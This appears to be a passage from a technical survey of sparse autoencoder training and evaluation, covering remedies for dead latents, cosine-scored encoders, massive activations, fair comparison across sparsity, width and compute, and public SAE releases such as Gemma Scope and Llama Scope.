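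**AuxK**, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, uses the same idea but selects fewer latents. It flags a latent as dead after about 10 million tokens without an activation. For each input it takes the flagged latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and asks them to reconstruct the main SAE's error:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

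Here $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction from the selected dead latents. AuxK increases training compute by only about 10%, because it reuses the pre-activations from the main pass.

The **pre-activation loss** in Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe is cruder. It penalises each inactive latent in proportion to how far its pre-activation is below its threshold. This gives dead latents a gradient on every input, but the gradient only raises their pre-activations and doesn't direct them towards the SAE's errors.

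**Initialisation** can be chosen to keep latents from dying. One method starts each encoder direction parallel to the matching decoder direction. If the two directions are unrelated, an active latent is as likely to increase the reconstruction error as to reduce it, and training lowers the activations of latents that increase it. If they are parallel, the latent adds back part of what it detected, which reduces the error as long as the activation isn't too large.

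The starting bias matters too. Anthropic's recipe sets it so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. In an SAE with 1 million latents, the average latent would then fire on 1% of inputs, or about 330 times in that recipe's batch of 32,768. Nearly every latent therefore gets a training signal from the first step.

Gao and colleagues tested combinations of their remedies for dead latents on GPT-2 small. AuxK and the parallel start together accounted for most of the reduction, and the parallel start also substantially lowered the error. With both, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

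**Schedules** can have similar effects. Gradually increasing the sparsity penalty gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty pushes them strongly towards zero. Gao and colleagues also saw fewer dead latents when they used lower learning rates or lowered the rate late in training, but they describe these observations as anecdotal. The several decay schedules they tried did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed for convergence.

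A training schedule can even determine which methods a comparison can include. Naihin and Stambler wanted to include JumpReLU, but with 50 million training tokens they couldn't get L0 down to 80. The thresholds began at the right level, but L0 rose into the thousands within a few hundred steps and stayed there. Varying the penalty by a factor of more than 30 didn't fix this. They attribute the failure to their short training runs, which is consistent with Chanin's experience that Google DeepMind's recipe needs about 2 billion tokens.

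### What the TopK baselines received

The remedies for dead latents that mattered most for TopK were AuxK and initialising the encoder parallel to the decoder. Gao and colleagues' ReLU and Gated baselines had resampling or a penalty warm-up instead of AuxK, but they used the same initialisation.

AuxK doesn't require a TopK activation function, so the baselines could have used it too. Few of their latents died without it, but it could still have had a small effect. AuxK trains dead latents on the SAE's current errors at every step, while the baselines' resampling on GPT-2 small gave dead latents new directions only four times. Two SAEs with equally few dead latents could therefore differ in how well their latents have learned. Training the ReLU and Gated SAEs with AuxK would show whether it makes a difference.

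### Scoring latents by direction

Naihin and Stambler changed how the encoder scores a latent and tested the change both with and without AuxK. In a standard SAE, the score grows with the length of the input. Suppose one token's activation has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a latent's encoder direction, while another has length 100 and a similarity of only 0.2. If the encoder direction has length one, the standard scores are 9 and 20, so the poorer match wins. Many language models rescale the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer reads it, which suggests that length is mostly irrelevant to the model. Their cosine-scored SAE computes

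$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x \rVert^{a}\cos(x, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where $x$ is the input after subtracting the decoder bias, $w_i$ is the encoder direction, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. With $a = 0$ only direction counts, apart from the bias, and $a = 1$ gives an ordinary dot product. One variant shares a single $a$ among all latents, and the other adjusts it for each latent.

The main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs of width 65,536 on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. All trained on 500 million tokens with AuxK and an L0 of 80. The probing score is the accuracy of probes that use one latent, averaged over eight classification datasets.

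| | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Dead latents | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |

The gap between the standard SAE and the better cosine variant averages 14.6 percentage points over three training seeds, far more than the variation between seeds. Dead latents can't explain the gap, because both SAEs have hardly any. Better reconstruction can't explain it either.

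A separate set of SAEs, each with a width of 16,384, was trained on 50 million tokens without AuxK. The table compares the standard SAE with the variant that has a separate exponent for each latent.

| Layer | Dead latents, standard | Dead latents, cosine | Gain in variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points |

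The variant with a shared exponent did about as well at layers 9 and 27 but did worse than the standard SAE at layer 18, where 85.3% of its latents died. So without the auxiliary loss, conclusions about cosine scoring depend on the variant tested.

The two conditions together suggest that cosine scoring improves reconstruction without AuxK but barely affects it with AuxK. Most of the gain probably comes from keeping more latents alive, which AuxK also does. Someone who saw only the runs without AuxK could conclude that cosine scoring improves reconstruction in general, and someone who saw only the runs with AuxK could conclude that the scoring rule has no effect on latent survival. The probing advantage must have another source, because it remains when every latent is alive.

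The runs without AuxK, however, also had a quarter of the width and a tenth of the training tokens, so this isn't a clean two-by-two experiment. Naihin and Stambler report dead latents and variance explained for those runs, but not probing scores. We therefore can't tell how much AuxK changes the probing gap.

The main comparison also has a small confound. Naihin and Stambler state that only the encoder score changes, but in their appendix the standard encoder starts at 0.1 times the decoder, while the cosine encoder starts equal to the decoder. For an input of length 100, the standard pre-activation starts at 10 times the cosine similarity, and the cosine-scored one at 64 times. Gao and colleagues found that starting scale made little difference to TopK SAEs with parallel encoders and decoders, so the mismatch probably accounts for little of the gap. This would be easy to test by giving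 the standard SAE a larger starting scale.

A single starting value can determine whether the cosine SAE fails or outperforms the standard one. The usual starting value of $b$ gives scores of about 64 on a model with 4,096 dimensions. In one layer of Mistral-7B, activations have a length of only about 6, and every latent died in a short run. When Naihin and Stambler matched the starting scale to the activations instead, the cosine SAE explained more variance than the standard one at every layer they tested.

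### How secure is the probing gap?

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Naihin and Stambler report three experiments that compare standard and cosine-scored BatchTopK SAEs at the same stated layer, width, L0 and budget of 50 million tokens:

| Experiment | Standard | Cosine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of selection rules | 0.530 | 0.648 | 0.118 |
| Change of score after training | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.072 |
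| Comparison of sparsity levels | 0.731 | 0.816 | 0.085 |

The cosine SAE scores better in every experiment, but the standard SAE's score varies by 0.20 across experiments, which is more than the headline gap. The experiments must differ in something other than the listed settings, so only comparisons within one row are reliable.

Eliminating dead latents doesn't necessarily improve probing accuracy. Naihin and Stambler tested AbsTopK SAEs, which keep the k latents with the largest absolute values. With a standard encoder, 92.4% of the latents died despite AuxK. Fixing the length of every encoder direction at one left no dead latents, but probing accuracy fell slightly, from 0.690 to 0.668. Cosine scoring raised accuracy to 0.827, with 6.2% of the latents dead.

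They argue that the gap arises because standard SAEs fill their dictionaries with latents that detect input length, and so never learn many of the concepts. They matched latents between the two dictionaries and found that about 87% of the gap came from latents with no counterpart in the standard SAE.

The score-change experiment in the table's second row suggests a different explanation. Naihin and Stambler applied the cosine rule to a trained standard SAE without changing its weights. Its probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as that of a cosine SAE trained from scratch. The reverse change lowered a cosine SAE's accuracy to 0.698. If the standard dictionary lacked the concepts, changing the score after training shouldn't recover them. The dictionary may contain the right directions, but the standard rule may activate them on the wrong tokens. However, this experiment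 used a tenth as many tokens as the main one, and the swapped SAE explained only 60% of the variance, down from 71%, so it isn't a usable substitute.

Input scaling, which is part of the training recipe, can also remove length. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before it reaches the SAE. Inputs to a standard encoder then differ very little in length between tokens, so cosine scoring might add much less. Naihin and Stambler tried an SAE that removes the input's length before encoding and restores it after decoding. It gained 11.6 points in a single run, most of the headline gap, without a learned exponent. Training a standard SAE with Gao and colleagues' preprocessing would show how much of the advantage requires a new encoder.

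### Massive activations

Some inputs are extreme enough to distort training and evaluation by themselves. Massive activations are very large values that a language model produces in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, the latents found only in the standard dictionary fired on tokens whose activation vectors were, on average, 48 times as long as the overall mean, which suggests massive activations may be involved there too.

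*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how far such values dominate in ten language models. In the middle layers, the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

An SAE that reconstructs PC1 well will therefore report a high variance explained, whatever it does with the rest. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, then

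$$\text{unexplained share outside PC1} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w$ is about 0.999, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. PC1's dominance needn't change how two SAEs rank on the same activations, because nearly all of their error is outside PC1. But it makes large differences look tiny, and it means percentages from different models or preprocessing methods can't be compared.

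The effect on the dictionary is more serious. Suppose the signal is $a$ times a direction $v$. An SAE could represent it with one latent that points along $v$, or with two latents at 60 degrees to $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both latents have activation $a$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the result is $a v$. Training a TopK SAE does not favour one latent over two, provided the SAE stays within its limit of $k$ active latents, or one choice of $u$ over another. Different random seeds can therefore produce different, equally accurate solutions. Delisle and Tan call the latents that share PC1 in this way "tiles".

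Tiles also look very important when researchers delete them one at a time. Removing $d_2$ from the example leaves a squared error of $a^2$, as large as if the whole signal were missing, and three quarters of that error is along $u$, where the input had no component. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one raised the language model's loss. They counted a latent as matched if an SAE trained from another seed had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In the five most affected models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

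Massive activations also use up capacity. On the small share of tokens that have them, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of the models were at least slightly aligned with PC1.

### Five methods on the same activations

Delisle and Tan then trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations with equal widths and training budgets. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recur in another seed. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary activations and the second is for activations with PC1 removed.

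| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 → 79.5 | 17.5 → 64 | 11.5 → 66.5 | 11 → 92 | 100 → 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 → 85.5 | 14 → 87 | 12 → 89 | 86 → 94.5 | 98.5 → 97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 → 98 | 33 → 95 | 32 → 100 | 47 → 97 | 97 → 99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 → 88 | 72.5 → 87 | 76 → 89 | 79 → 96 | 97 → 99 |

The gap between methods in seed agreement depends heavily on the input. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ReLU leads TopK by 91 points with the ordinary activations and by one point without PC1. On Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the lead is modest even with the ordinary activations. These numbers don't show which method reconstructs best or has the clearest latents.

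The L1 penalty, rather than the ReLU activation function, is responsible for most of the difference in the first numbers. In the two-latent example, the activations add up to $2a$, while a single aligned latent has an activation of $a$, so the L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, recurrence rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

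With the penalty, the number of latents with intermediate alignment rose from about 65 to 1,307, but most of them now recurred across seeds. The penalty seems to have made one solution preferable to the alternatives, though not the simplest one, in which a single aligned latent replaces the tiles.

Gated SAEs fit the same explanation, since their L1 penalty acts on the gate and not on the output. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on the output raised recurrence from 11% to as much as 98%. A somewhat weaker version, applied only to the parameters that set magnitudes, raised recurrence to 89%. Applying it only to the encoder weights shared with the gate had no effect.

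The methods weren't perfectly matched. The JumpReLU SAEs used thresholds recalibrated on a schedule instead of learned ones, and the ReLU and Gated SAEs had only roughly the same L0 as the others. The L0 mismatch hardly matters for ReLU, because the result held when Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with much closer L0. Gated was far more sensitive. On Pythia-6.9B, raising its penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 lowered L0 from about 70 to 58 and raised recurrence from 15% to 77%. The choice between these two coefficients would determine whether a paper ranked Gated near TopK or well ahead of it.

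### Taking the outlier direction out

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called PC1 bypass, which changes the SAE's input without changing how the SAE works. They subtract the mean activation and each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the remainder, and add both back to its reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it relies on, but the SAE doesn't have to represent them.

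Bypass raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the models where massive activations had disrupted it. It also lowered the error outside PC1 in every model tested, by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the others. On Qwen-2.5-7B, 7,638 of the 14,336 latents fired on more than about one token in a thousand with bypass, compared with 5,098 without it.

Bypass uses an extra number for each token, the strength of PC1, on top of its 64 latents. Delisle and Tan controlled for this by reducing the limit to 63 latents. The SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement on Qwen-2.5-7B and between 68% and 80% on three other models, so most of the gain doesn't come from the larger budget.

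They also tried to fix the problem by initialising one latent along PC1. On GPT-2 this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised recurrence from 5.5% to 68%. But the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, and fewer latents stayed in use. With an already trained SAE, researchers can leave PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. Between 77.5% and 96% of the top 50 latents then recur, although the reconstruction is no better.

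Ordinary preprocessing can have much of the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs use the input scaling of Gao and colleagues. Their error share outside PC1 is 10.9 times the overall share on raw activations, but only 1.03 times on the scaled activations that the SAEs actually receive. Someone who adopts TopK without the scaling could therefore run into a problem that the original recipe largely avoided. Dropping the first token can also help on some models. It cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

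The evidence so far is against bypass being a simpler way to get the probing gains of cosine scoring. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents at a time, and bypass changed the average accuracy over four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. However, their models did not include Qwen3-8B, and on Gemma 2 2B, which both papers used, cosine scoring gained only 3.4 points. A test with 20 latents can also miss a difference that would show up with one. Still, cosine scoring may depend on removing differences in length between all tokens, which removing a single dominant direction does not do.

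## Matching sparsity, width and compute

The same penalty coefficient gives different L0s in different methods, because each method penalises something different, so researchers usually compare SAEs at equal L0. For L1, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, they find the coefficient for a given L0 by trial and error. A TopK SAE has no penalty coefficient, and its L0 equals k from the first training step.

The training set-up in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is typical. The researchers needed SAEs at six L0 levels from 50 to 820. For TopK and BatchTopK, they could set k to each level, and for JumpReLU, they could specify a target L0 in the code. For L1 and Gated SAEs, they tried a grid of six penalty values each, from 0.012 to 0.06 for L1 and from 0.012 to 0.08 for Gated. A grid like this can cover the right range of L0, but the SAEs seldom match the chosen levels exactly.

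Gao and colleagues filled such gaps by interpolating linearly between neighbouring SAEs on logarithmic axes. If one ReLU SAE has an error of 0.20 at an L0 of 100 and the next has an error of 0.16 at an L0 of 160, the estimated error at an L0 of 128 is 0.178.

### Curves that cross

Even at equal L0, the winner can depend on which L0 the researchers pick. The errors in this table are invented:

| L0 | Error of method A | Error of method B |
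|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Method A is better at an L0 of 20 and method B is better at 100, so a paper that tested only one level could report either as the winner. Comparing them at the same sparsity coefficient would be even more misleading. If a coefficient of 0.02 gives A an L0 of 100 and B an L0 of 20, A's error is 0.18 and B's is 0.34, but most of that gap comes from A's extra active latents.

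SAEs with equal L0 can also differ in other ways. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight kinds of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, on a model that plays Othello. Five were trained on raw activations and three on standardised ones, so their latents activate on different scales. The paper warns that its comparison at matched L0 is "not one quantity measured eight ways".

### Equal width, equal parameters or equal compute

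An ordinary SAE with M latents on activations of dimension n has about 2nM weights, and each training step takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every activation in the batch. Doubling the width M therefore doubles both the parameters and the compute. If two ordinary SAEs train on the same number of activations, matching them on width, parameters or compute also matches them on the other two. This no longer holds when a new architecture or loss changes the parameters or compute needed per latent.

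When Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the Gated SAE with a ReLU baseline, they gave the baseline 50% more latents to match the 50% extra compute that the Gated loss needs. The tied Gated encoder adds only two parameters per latent, so the baseline also had about 50% more weights than the Gated SAE.

Their comparison shows which method gives the better trade-off for a given amount of training compute. A comparison at equal width would have shown whether the gate and its loss produce a better dictionary of the same size, regardless of training compute. Someone who trains an SAE once and then studies its latents for months would probably care more about the equal-width comparison.

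The extra latents should have helped the baseline, so the Gated SAE's lead would probably have been larger at equal width. As a rough guide, Gao and colleagues' fitted formula for TopK SAEs on GPT-4 predicts that, at a width of 131,072 with 32 active latents, 50% more latents lower the error by about 3%, while doubling the active latents lowers it by about 11%. The Gated SAE's width disadvantage was therefore probably small compared with the main result, that Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents. But this estimate may not carry over to the ReLU baselines, because the formula describes fully trained TopK SAEs and the baselines sometimes lost many of their extra latents.

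Rajamanoharan and colleagues could also have kept the widths equal and trained the baseline for longer. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.6th power of its width. By that rule, a baseline with 50% more latents needs about 28% more tokens to converge, so training it on the same number of tokens leaves it further from convergence.

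Compute can also be measured in more than one way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the Gated loss usually lengthens training by much less than 50%, because much of the time is spent running the language model to produce activations or reading stored ones. At equal width, the two methods would have had fairly similar training times.

### When the match decides the winner

The choice of which quantity to match probably changed only the size of the lead in the Gated paper, but it changes which method wins for the Switch SAE. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary among several small TopK SAEs, called experts, and adds a router that sends each activation to one of them. With N experts, a Switch SAE needs about 1/N of the compute of a TopK SAE of equal width.

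They trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with L0s between 8 and 128, and matched them in two ways:

| | TopK | Switch, 8 experts, equal compute | Switch, 16 experts, equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 24,576 | 196,608 | 24,576 |
| Weights | 38 million | 302 million | 38 million |
| Compute per activation | 1 | About 1 | About 1/16 |
| Error compared with TopK | – | Lower | Higher |

A paper that reported only the middle column would recommend the Switch SAE, while one that reported only the last column would recommend TopK unless compute was scarce. Mudide and colleagues think the Switch SAE does worse at equal width because several experts have to learn the same feature. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of decoder directions had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in the TopK SAEs. So some of the 196,608 latents in the middle column are probably near-duplicates,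 and the number of distinct concepts may have grown less than the width.

Matching parameters causes a different problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes a TopK SAE in which each decoder direction has only a few non-zero entries, at fixed random positions, and the encoder shares the decoder's weights. On a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, an Expander SAE with 4,096 latents and 50 non-zero entries per direction has about a tenth of the decoder weights of an ordinary (dense) SAE of the same width. The dense SAE recovers more of the model's loss, 94.7% against 85.9%.

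To match the Expander SAE's number of decoder weights, the dense SAE has to shrink to 400 latents. The Expander SAE then does better by 10 to 21 percentage points across the budgets tested. On Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, the dense SAE does better, recovering 76.7% with 240 latents, compared with 70.7% for an Expander SAE with 16,384 latents.

Mendoza-Smith writes that matching parameters this way "changes the sparse-coding problem, not just the budget". Both SAEs on Llama use 64 latents per token, which is more than a quarter of the dense SAE's dictionary. That dictionary also has far fewer latents than the layer's 2,048 dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition, even if it scores well on loss recovered.

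Most of the dense SAE's lead also came from the encoder. When Mendoza-Smith replaced both encoders with a stronger search algorithm, the gap on Llama fell from 6.0 points to 0.7. On Qwen2.5-3B, the Expander SAE went from 1.2 points behind to 0.5 ahead. The experiments were small, with about 200,000 training tokens in the main setting. The parameter match also counts only decoder weights, which leaves out the dense SAE's separate encoder.

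Matching width is the more natural way to compare dictionaries if few latents die, because each method then has about the same number of working latents to represent concepts, but matching compute is more useful to someone deciding what to train.

### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a dictionary has a correct L0, and that an SAE trained well below it learns latents that mix several features. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 instead treats L0 as a neutral setting.

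An example from their proof shows why. Take two features at right angles, each with a strength of 1 when present. The first appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that points along the first feature reconstructs it perfectly but misses the second when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent halfway between the two features reconstructs the pair exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 when the first appears alone, so its average is 0.2. Training therefore favours the halfway latent.

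They then trained BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic activations with five features, of which two were active on average. The first feature tended to be active with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each also included some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were active, the latents included a negative amount of it.

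A larger version had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. On a chart of error against L0, the correct dictionary would have looked much worse. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5.

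This undermines the usual evidence more than crossing curves do, because comparing methods over a wider range of L0 doesn't necessarily help. If most of the range is below the correct L0, a method can have the lower curve there because it mixes features more effectively.

### Estimating the correct L0

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

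$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the width and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two unit vectors each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

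On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At very low L0, both methods had high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and poor sparse probing scores. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU's probing scores were much better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU copes better because each latent has its own threshold. One shared threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others. But they trained JumpReLU with most of Anthropic's recipe, which passes gradients through the jump to all the weights, and they suggest that this may matter too. The learning rates and the remedies for dead latents also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

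Comparing two SAEs at the same L0 can therefore favor one of them. If BatchTopK does best at an L0 of 200 and JumpReLU at 275, a comparison at 200 tests only BatchTopK at its best. Testing each at its own best L0 avoids this, but their reconstruction errors would not be comparable because one SAE uses more latents per input. Researchers would have to compare the SAEs on something else, such as probing performance.

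The best L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. An SAE with 50% more latents, like the baseline in the Gated paper, may therefore perform best at a higher L0.

The evidence is less conclusive for language models than for toy models. Some curves of $c_{\text{dec}}$, including that for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, are nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. They also find that probing performance peaks just before $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to climb at low L0, which isn't always where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest.

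The best L0 may depend on what the SAE is used for. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved probing up to a point but made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. Still, public SAEs commonly have L0s below 100, even on large models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that this is too low for Gemma 2 2B.

### A benchmark with known features

Synthetic data can test more directly whether a better error curve means better latents, because researchers know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. As in language, a few features are common and most are rare. Many features are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only when its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

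The L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs all had a width of 4,096 and were trained on 200 million samples. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each level. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.

For L1 and JumpReLU, an automatic controller adjusts the penalty during training to reach the target L0. It multiplies the coefficient by a factor $m$, which it updates at every step:

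$$m \leftarrow m\,(1 \pm \Delta), \qquad \Delta = 0.0003\; g\, \tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell} - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is a running average of L0 and $\ell^*$ is the target. The sign is positive when L0 is too high and negative when it is too low. The factor $g$ is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which prevents overshooting. If the target is 25 and L0 stays at 30, the penalty grows by about a third in 1,000 steps. A full run has about 195,000 steps.

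The controller removes the search for a coefficient, but the methods still reach their final L0 by different paths. BatchTopK has its final L0 from the start, while the L1 penalty grows over the first third of the run before the controller takes over. The path can affect which features an SAE learns. In the 50-feature experiments, a BatchTopK SAE that moved down from an L0 of 20 to the correct 11 learned the right features, but one that moved up from 2 never fully recovered.

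The benchmark uses two measures of how well latents match true features. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and averages the F1 scores.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close throughout. Ranking by reconstruction error would therefore have put Matryoshka SAEs, which had the best latents, well down the list.

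Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions while holding L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less variance. The Matching Pursuit SAE explained more, although its latents matched the true features less well. Its stronger encoder seems to use accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

### Matryoshka at low L0

The Matryoshka SAE lost much of its lead at the lowest L0s, probably because many of its latents were dead or nearly dead (as they were at an L0 of 15) rather than because of a weakness in the nested loss. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents on the error of the complete SAE, but a dead latent among the first 128 has a much larger error to correct, because those latents must reconstruct the input by themselves.

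Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested group its own auxiliary loss, based on the error at that level. This left fewer dead latents and improved the scores, most of all at low L0. Because the two versions differ only in the auxiliary loss, the improvement is good evidence that dead latents caused at least part of the fall. Some latents still died with the new loss, so the comparison doesn't show how a Matryoshka SAE would score with no dead latents.

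### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum test. Every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, because real activations may contain structure that the synthetic data lacks.

Several results on the synthetic data match those from language models. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but score well, as they do on SAEBench. SAEs also do worse than classifiers trained directly on the activations, which reach an average F1 of 0.974 on the synthetic data. Because the benchmark reproduces some known rankings, its explanations for them are more credible. It is less certain that the benchmark would rank a new method correctly.

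The choice of synthetic data can favour a method. Matryoshka SAEs were designed for general and specific concepts that overlap, and about two thirds of the benchmark's features belong to hierarchies. The ranking held when the researchers used deeper hierarchies, changed the strength of the correlations, or changed how often features appear, but they reported no results for data without a hierarchy.

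It did not hold completely when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more from one input to the next. The L1 SAE's directions then matched the true features best, although its F1 score fell, as did the others'. The researchers don't know why. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly those features overlap and correlate, so these settings are partly guesses.

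Training one SAE on the benchmark takes only 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Chanin later used the benchmark to train 35 SAEs, covering five architectures at seven L0 levels, which takes roughly 9 to 12 hours at that speed. Researchers can therefore run a full sweep of L0 with several seeds on synthetic data, while on a language model they often have to settle for a few L0s and one seed.

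## Comparing dictionaries released by different groups

Few groups can afford to train many SAEs on a modern language model, so most researchers download ones that others have trained. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored over 20 million gigabytes of activations to produce about 2,000 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

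Researchers often test whether a finding depends on the SAE by repeating it on another group's release. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a study of the text descriptions attached to latents, replicates its result from Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 on the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The language model, the training recipe and the width all change together. That is fine when the replication succeeds, as it did here, because a result that holds across several changes is probably general. If it had failed, there would have been no way to tell which change was responsible. Papers that look for differences between releases always have this problem.

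### What differs between releases

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's second suite, built for Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. Smaller teams also publish SAEs. For example, the post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers sets for three Gemma models, trained with leftover compute and largely untuned settings. The table combines details from these releases with a comparison of public suites in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

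| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope | Community Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 1B |
| Training text | Similar to Gemma 1's pretraining data | Similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data | SlimPajama | Proprietary | The Pile |
| Activation function in training | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | TopK | BatchTopK |
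| Notable loss terms | L0 penalty | Penalty for missing a target L0, penalty on frequent latents, Matryoshka loss | None listed | None listed | Matryoshka loss |
| Width | 16,000 to 1 million | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 32,000 |
| L0 | Several levels per layer | 10 to 150 | 50 in training | 50 or 100 | 40 on Gemma 2 2B, 60 on 9B |

Settings can also change together within one suite. Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, most others on 8 billion and the widest on 16 billion. For one model, Qwen-Scope offers SAEs of width 32,000 only with an L0 of 50 and SAEs of width 128,000 only with an L0 of 100, so comparing the two widths also means comparing two sparsity levels.

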